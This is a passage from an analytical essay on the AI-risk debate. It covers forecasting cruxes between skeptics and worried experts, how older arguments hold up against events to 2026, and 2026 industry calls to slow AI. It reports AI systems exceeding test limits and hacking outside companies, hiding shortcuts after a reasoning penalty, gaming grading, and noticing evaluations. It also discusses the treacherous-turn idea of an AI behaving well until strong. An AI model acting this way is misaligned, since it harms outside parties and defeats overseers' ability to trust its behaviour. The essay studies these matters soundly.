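| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
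| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The last question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and among the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics considered an AI solution more likely than the worried did, but neither group's answers suggest that such a solution would make them much more worried. The same was true of several other popular topics, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether the government would require companies to test models before release.

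Each group's best crux before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their views at all if those researchers became much less worried. The worried would give at least some weight to the superforecasters' views.

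### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The most useful question for bringing the groups together was about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evidence had to come from real-world conditions or close simulations.

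Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. These are their estimates of catastrophe:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

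A yes would actually push them further apart, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would barely move. A no would bring them closer. To combine the two cases, the organizers used a compromise between Blake's and Yael's chances of a yes, about 22%:

(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points

That is one point less than the present gap, or about 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues' own figure is 5.35%, on a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

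If we use Yael's 31.5% instead of the compromise, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as it is now. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, for the same reason that the skeptic on the call couldn't expect to become more worried. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. So all of the expected narrowing comes from their different forecasts of what the evaluator will find, and those forecasts were not very far apart.

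A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't, but both would put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it came. Alice's overall estimate is then about 60% and Bob's about 1%, but they would agree once it arrived. Nobody in the collaboration found a question resolving before 2030 that worked like this. Rosenberg and colleagues say they may have missed better cruxes, and that seven years may be too short to settle a dispute about 2100.

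The worried also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but one would go from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system able to do all this would probably reveal that ability to testers only if it was aligned. Opposite reactions like these are why the worried group's median after a yes is still 25% (first row of the earlier table).

The question was still open in late 2026. Evaluators had reported parts of what it describes, but none appears to have publicly concluded that leading models have all three abilities under its conditions. There seem to be no published follow-up forecasts from the 22 participants, so it is not known whether their views have since changed.

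### Can people predict what would change their minds?

Naming a crux in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but only if people know how they would react. The collaboration gives some reasons to doubt that they do. The worried group's median estimate if the answer to the question about two escalating disasters turned out to be yes was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. They also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet growing political attention to AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

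People on the same side can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Stella and Vincent were both in the worried group. Stella would lower the estimate of the risk to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, and people who could control such powerful AI would probably be safe. Vincent would raise it to 60%, because AI that could cause that much growth could probably also cause a catastrophe.

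Both answers are reasonable. But if neither side had given its answer beforehand, each could have responded to an economic boom by claiming to have expected it.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. By the same rough division as for the tournament, the skeptics' final 0.12% implies a risk of about 0.13% if such AI arrives, and the worried group's 20% implies about 23%. So here too, most of the disagreement was about what happens after such AI arrives.

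At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10. These were the medians:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

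The worried gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes in the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The worried expected most of the danger this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median year was 2045 for the worried and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

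This makes it hard to say the skeptics find the whole idea absurd. They thought robots would lag behind software, some important tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. If they are right about the pace, people will have centuries to learn how to control AI.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The wider set includes outcomes far milder than extinction, and the two groups still disagreed about extinction itself. The median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. Someone who gives a 20% chance of disaster between 2200 and 3023 may also mean only that anything could happen by then. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not the 30% implied by the last row. Medians need not add up, but the mismatch is another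 reason not to read much into the exact numbers.

### How far to trust a theoretical argument

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would soon wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried thought it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

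Teshi, a participant on the worried side, noticed that both sides multiplied probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Skeptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out and got a low chance of extinction, while the worried listed what must go right for humanity to survive and got a low chance of survival. Both methods are open to the multiple-stage fallacy.

This reflected a disagreement about how far to trust theory. The worried were more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, such as the case for instrumental convergence, while skeptics wanted to see the behavior happen. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. The forecasts fit this difference. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median estimate to 2% and leave the skeptics'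 unchanged, while an evaluator's demonstration of dangerous abilities would multiply the skeptics' median by ten.

Critics who make the cleverness claim could fairly say they would expect this split, with the worried trusting long arguments and the skeptics resisting them. But the skeptics' policy is close to Scott Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness, which rejects sound arguments along with bad ones. How well it works here depends on how often theoretical arguments about new technology have turned out to be right, which nobody in the collaboration measured. The account of the two worldviews comes mostly from the organizers' reading of the discussions.

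### What could explain the stalemate?

Failing to agree after a long discussion is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Four explanations for the dispute about AI seem plausible, and several may be true at once.

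The first is different starting assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that ideally rational people can't knowingly keep disagreeing if they began with the same prior beliefs. That condition is doubtful for most real disputes and plainly fails here. People can also reasonably stay confident when a discussion brings up nothing new. According to *Deliberation and confidence change*, it may even be rational to become more confident if you expected objections and nobody raised any.

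The participants' forecasts suggest that they disagree about what the evidence would mean, as well as about where they start. If they differed only in their starting points, the same evidence should multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by about the same factor. After a yes on the evaluator question, Yael's odds would rise by a factor of about 1.5. Two skeptics, Gus and Kim, would both go to 5%, Gus from 0.5% and Kim from 0.02%, which would raise their odds by factors of about 10 and 260.

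That fits the second explanation, that the two groups trust theory to different degrees, since a demonstration tells you more if you gave the theory little credit beforehand. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, also traces the dispute to beliefs about causes and effects more than to moral values. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both groups theoretical arguments from other fields, choosing ones whose outcomes are known but unfamiliar to the participants. If trust in theory drives the dispute, the worried should find these arguments more convincing than the skeptics do. The results would also show which group's level of trust produces better forecasts.

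The third possibility is loyalty to peers. The cruxes about other people's opinions could be evidence of it, but Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a more innocent reading, in which people would take a change of mind among experts they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. One test would be to show participants the same new argument, labeled as coming from either their own side or the other. Loyal people would respond to the label even when they could check the argument themselves. Another test would be to tell participants that their peers had changed their minds for a reason the participants already knew and had rejected. This should move loyal people more than people who only want new information.

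The last explanation is motive. Some of the worried have built careers on AI safety, and superforecasters have reputations for not falling for dramatic predictions. We would expect a motivated person to accept welcome evidence more readily than unwelcome evidence of the same strength. We can check this against the participants' written forecasts. If an evaluator finds all three abilities, Gus and Kim should go to about 5%. If 2030 ends without such a finding, Yael should go down to 19.4%. Someone may have a good reason not to move as promised, such as poor tests or other news that pointed the other way. But if people on one side moved as promised only when the result suited them, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning.

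The stalemate alone is little evidence that either side was rationalizing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two honest groups with different assumptions have a 90% chance of still disagreeing after eight weeks, and two groups of rationalizers have a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, which should hardly change anyone's opinion. The stalemate also doesn't show which side is rationalizing. If a skeptic thinks the worried must be rationalizing because 80 hours of work by well-informed opponents did not persuade them, the skeptic has to explain why the skeptics, who did that work, were not persuaded either. The worried face the same problem if they say that the skeptics refused to listen.

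## Arguments of the 2010s checked against events to 2026

Beliefs based on sound reasoning should hold up better against new evidence than rationalizations do. By December 2026, ten years of evidence had accumulated on the technical claims in Cegłowski's talk, and slightly more on those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's essays of the same period. Cegłowski was right about what would make AI succeed, but wrong about most of what he thought would follow. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claims have held up better overall, though one of the problems they stressed has turned out to be partly easier than they suggested, and two of the claims most important to their conclusion are still unresolved.

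| Claim | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Cegłowski** | |
| AI succeeds by pouring data into simple networks | Largely supported |
| Trained networks offer nothing to improve recursively | Contradicted |
| An AI needs a long childhood among humans | Contradicted |
| AI risk is inaccessible to experiment | Contradicted, except for the last step |
| People can't build secure software, let alone safe minds | Supported, but it helps the worried |
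| **Bostrom and Yudkowsky** | |
| Human values are very hard to specify | Contradicted for understanding them, open for acting on them |
| Capability may jump within days | Open, with steady growth so far |
| AI systems will pursue instrumental goals | Supported in a weak form |
| An AI may behave well only while it is weak | Open |

Adding these verdicts up into a score would be a mistake, because someone else could pick different claims, and some claims are much easier to refute than others. A claim that something *may* happen is hard to contradict. Cegłowski was giving a 45-minute talk with a lot of jokes, and he stated several of his points without qualification. Bostrom wrote a long book full of qualifications, and warned in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong".

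We also need to check what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, rather than their critics' versions. In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski illustrates the danger with a robot that researchers build to tell jokes. It improves itself over a weekend until its jokes kill everyone who hears them. He tells the audience that this is a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" them. In his version of the paper clip story, the machine "becomes sentient" before it turns the world into paper clips, but Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system with a goal. Cegłowski also quotes Yudkowsky's account of what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and tells his listeners to write the code. Yudkowsky had offered that sentence as a poetic summary of the goal, not as a design.

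### "No place to recursively tweak"

Cegłowski's most technical objection was based on how AI worked in 2016. He said it was succeeding through "absolutely massive amounts of data" and relatively simple neural networks, which was also a good description of the language models that followed. He concluded that a trained network has "no place to recursively tweak" to make it better, "short of retraining on even more data". If so, an AI could not set off the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom feared.

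Read literally, the sentence is still fairly accurate, since companies get much of their progress by training new models. But an AI system can write training code, run experiments and look for better methods, and its developers can use the results to train its successor. Methods other than adding data also help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that work.

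The best evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had unusual access to the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the true figure could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

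Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, explains what a doubling would mean. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress has two sources, more computing power for training and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

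0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

If methods supplied two-thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In Cotra's simple model, computing power and labor matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labor, and improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Cotra's very uncertain guess is ten times the labor.

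Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its November finding, because Anthropic redacted it. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. But even a speedup of 1.3 times would contradict Cegłowski if AI caused a good part of it. METR's view has shifted since May, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low, although it thought the company had not shown this. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from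 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

It is much less clear how far this process can go. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time is 33 times greater when extrapolated from benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times greater than in Google's. If AI research depends mostly on judgment and messy work, AI may speed it up for a while and then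 help less.

### Childhood and experiment

Cegłowski also thought that an AI would need something like a childhood. Humans need years of contact with the world to become intelligent, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. He therefore expected that an AI's development would "necessarily take place on human timescales", and said we would have to babysit it for decades before it could enslave us.

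Language models instead learn from what people have already written, much faster than anyone could read it. By 2026, Anthropic could release a clearly stronger model two and a half months after the last one. Cegłowski did see the important point that intelligence belongs to a whole civilization as well as to individual minds. He pointed out that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips. Language models similarly depend on other people's knowledge, but they could get it from the written record without growing up among humans.

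He said AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The last four words limit the claim to 2016, but it was too strong even then. Two months after the talk, OpenAI described an AI that had learned to play a boat racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it scored more points by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. By 2026, companies and governments were running experiments on whether AI systems stay within their instructions, notice when they are being tested, or undermine the people monitoring them.

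Nobody can safely run the most informative experiment, which would give a possibly hostile system a real chance to take over. This part of Cegłowski's complaint still holds, but it applies equally to skeptics who are confident that such a system would fail.

Another of his arguments has held up well, but it supports worrying about AI. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so nobody should expect to build a safe value system into a mind that keeps rewriting itself. He was mocking the alarmists' hopes of a solution. But if he was right that people can't do this, and companies build very capable AI anyway, we should be more worried.

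### Understanding what people want

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought human values would be very hard to specify. In 2008, Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to teach AIs to value human happiness by training them to recognize signs of it, such as smiles. He objected that a powerful AI might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces, which could match what it had learned better than happy people do. Bostrom pointed out that a programmer can't write "happiness" into the code without first defining it in terms a computer can use.

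Language models have made part of this problem much easier. If you ask one how to make people smile, it won't normally suggest paralyzing their faces, which was one of Bostrom's examples of a goal gone wrong. It learned what people mean from their writing, without anyone having to define happiness. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this counted against what MIRI had written about the difficulty of specifying values. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, but not to care about it.

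Bostrom's book shows that, in his case, this was not a later invention. It says that an AI told to make us happy "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but would follow the goal it had been given anyway. But part of the original worry was that an AI might understand human values only once it was too powerful to correct, which would be too late for developers to use that understanding. AI came to understand them much earlier than that, which is good news that neither of them predicted.

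We don't yet know how reliably training makes a system act on what it understands. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved" and that developers can't guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less but did not necessarily take fewer, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. This resembles Yudkowsky's smiley faces on a small scale, because the training rewarded a sign of the behavior Google wanted rather than the behavior itself.

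### A jump within days

Bostrom defined a takeoff as the time from when AI reaches roughly human level to when it far surpasses all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to improve suddenly in one place, on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

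The most useful evidence so far is METR's measure of how long a task AI can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about another 22 months. That is very fast, but a jump of the kind Yudkowsky described would take weeks at most.

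Steady growth so far is only moderate evidence against a later jump, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected the fastest change after AI took over most of the work of improving itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing steady growth to this point is 90% if progress is always gradual and 60% if a jump is coming later. The record then favors gradual progress by 1.5 to 1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but still much faster than most governments could respond.

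A small public bet favored Yudkowsky. In 2022, he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The likelihood ratio is at least 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, but this is only one question, and both thought the result unlikely.

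### Instrumental goals and good behavior on tests

In his work on instrumental convergence, Bostrom listed shared subgoals that included staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky's best-known version is that an AI could harm you without hating you, because you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else".

AI systems have now taken unwanted actions because those actions helped them with a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without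 the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

This supports a weak form of the claim, that a capable system will sometimes take steps nobody wanted because they seem useful for the goal it was given. It does not show that AIs with almost any goal would seek power or protect themselves. The model took no unwanted steps of this kind in the other 34 runs, so the tendency was far from universal even with one model and one task.

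The skeptics Gebru and Bender offer another explanation for the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (the Japanese edition of an essay warning against AI hype), they attribute the incidents to poor security and argue that talk of runaway models lets companies blame their products for the companies' own failures. They are right that companies are responsible for what they release and how they test it. But poor security explains how a model could reach outside systems better than it explains why the model tried.

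Bostrom's most worrying claim is about what he called the treacherous turn. "While weak, an AI behaves cooperatively (increasingly so, as it gets smarter)", but when it is strong enough, it turns on people without warning. He expected weak AIs to cause some accidents, but fewer as systems improved, which would encourage people to trust them. He warned that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

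Part of this description fits what happened next. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have been more aware of being tested. AISI found in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that it would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

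In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Still, if today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good behavior is little evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

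A safe AI and an AI waiting for its chance would both pass most tests, so passing is very weak evidence of safety. A better test would reliably remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then check whether its behavior changes. If successively stronger models behaved just as well without that suspicion, the case for a treacherous turn would be much weaker.

### Does the new version forbid anything?

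When evidence goes against a view, people can revise the view honestly or make excuses for it. The two can be hard to tell apart, because people usually keep part of the old view either way. It helps to ask whether any possible event would show the new version to be wrong. For example, a skeptic might say that AI can't do original mathematics, and then, after it has, that mathematics never required real intelligence. That might be true, but the skeptic should then name something that does require real intelligence, before AI does that too.

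The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. This looks like an honest revision, since he says what changed his mind and we will know in 2030 if he was wrong. He may still have moved too far, because computers can check proofs, whereas METR's results suggest that AI is weaker at work that depends on judgment.

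The same month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts of the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had recently given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they called the acceleration "very unexpected". Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but it can still be refuted, because we could see whether anyone had.

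Mowshowitz comments that anyone who made a major update because of the report must have made a mistake earlier. That is fair, but an honest revision requires admitting a mistake. Admitting one is easier when the news supports your larger view, and people who already worried about AI had little reason to resist evidence that it was moving faster than they thought. We would learn more from how they respond if 2027 ends without the automated researchers they expect.

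Cotra's forecasts are especially easy to check. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five in January, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. The March figure had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, close to her original prediction. METR had changed its tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but she may have decided too quickly that she was wrong.

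Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On the same podcast in 2025, Erdil and a colleague were introduced as expecting 2045 or later. Erdil's forecast therefore also seems to have moved earlier, though the two dates may not refer to exactly the same thing.

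Because Erdil gave a number (20%), the outcome will count for or against the forecast. Suppose someone else gives the same event a 60% chance. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will favor that person by 3 to 1 (60 ÷ 20), and if it doesn't, it will favor Erdil by 2 to 1 (80 ÷ 40).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against expecting sudden change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and institutions were slow to adopt them. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions can be tested, whereas the general view is harder to refute because a defender could respond to almost any new AI ability by saying that hardly anyone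 uses it yet.

AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which casts some doubt on the forecasting prediction, though a narrow win might not count as meaningful. The prediction about persuasion is still open. AI has beaten professional canvassers and champion debaters at persuasion, but those results don't show that it can persuade people to harm themselves.

Later in 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team published a joint list of points they agreed on. One was that AI able to do essentially everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. This makes it clear what would refute the normal-technology theory. Kapoor's reaction to METR's new results in November 2026 was less informative. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short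 on open-ended tasks. To learn more from his lack of surprise, we would need to know what result would have surprised him.

METR's findings at Anthropic are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, because AI companies can adopt their own tools almost at once. The theory allows one industry to move faster than the rest. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and the danger of mistakes to slow adoption in medicine and engineering, so they would have to revise the theory if a doubling in the pace of research spread quickly to either field.

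Gebru and Bender's reply comes closer to rescuing a claim from contrary evidence. They also argued that AI's mathematical results that summer were less novel than they seemed, which experts can check for each result. But AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and those results are much harder to dismiss as unoriginal. If Gebru and Bender still hold their view, they should say what result would change it.

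People worried about AI risk face the same demand over the treacherous turn. If they count bad behavior as proof that AI is dangerous and good behavior as proof that it is hiding something, no behavior could count against their theory. They could avoid this by committing in advance to a test like the one with the suspicion removed, and saying how far a good result would lower their estimates of the risk.

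## Who gains from the belief? The 2026 calls to slow AI

Rationalization needs a motive, such as money, status or comfort. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to help slow their own industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that the most detailed proposal would burden startups and spare the largest companies. The proposal's terms are modest evidence against his claim. But nearly every position in this dispute benefits somebody, including the view that there is little to worry about.

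### The letter, the essays and the reply

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

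Amodei went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

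Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 at $83 each. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test the models, and could block both training and release.
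- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Models could not pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar appeals on the same day. It also quotes Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. His argument was about fixed costs. If following the rules cost $50 million a year, to use an invented figure, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

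### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. Suppose a chief executive who fears AI has a 40% chance of publicly calling for a slowdown. If the call could only cost the company money, an executive who doesn't fear AI might have a 4% chance of making it. A sincere executive would then be 10 times as likely to make the call as an insincere one. If the call also brings benefits, the 4% might rise to 20%, and the sincere executive would be only twice as likely to make it. So we need to know whether the call serves the speaker's interests.

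A slowdown would delay products and revenue. The warnings have also hurt AI leaders politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the current AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

On the other hand, a company loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a puzzle in which each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies might also save money on training. Competition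 law restricts agreements between rivals partly because they can be profitable, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

Warnings can also serve as advertising. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI now wrote most of the leading developers' software, although four years earlier it could barely write a sensible line. He meant this as a reason for governments to act quickly, but it would also work well in a sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice.

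Investors don't seem to have expected the November plan to hurt the company. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. That is one morning's trading in a volatile stock, and investors may have thought that Congress wouldn't pass the law. But if the plan were an obvious sacrifice, we would expect the price to fall.

The employees' letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than the number of signers suggests. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which requires no sacrifice now. Anthropic's staff signed alongside their chief executive, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement of support from OpenAI as a company. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that the new push for reform began when an Anthropic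 researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, and that Sacks suggested it was "orchestrated". That is possible, but the claim needs its own evidence. If critics treat staying at an AI company as a sign that the fear is fake, and leaving as a publicity stunt, nothing an employee does could count against their view.

Even a warning that required a large sacrifice would mainly show that the speaker isn't lying. People who rationalize usually believe what they say. If the warning costs the speaker money, a wish for money is less likely to have produced the belief, but the speaker may still have adopted it out of loyalty to friends or a wish to feel important.

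### Whom the terms would bind

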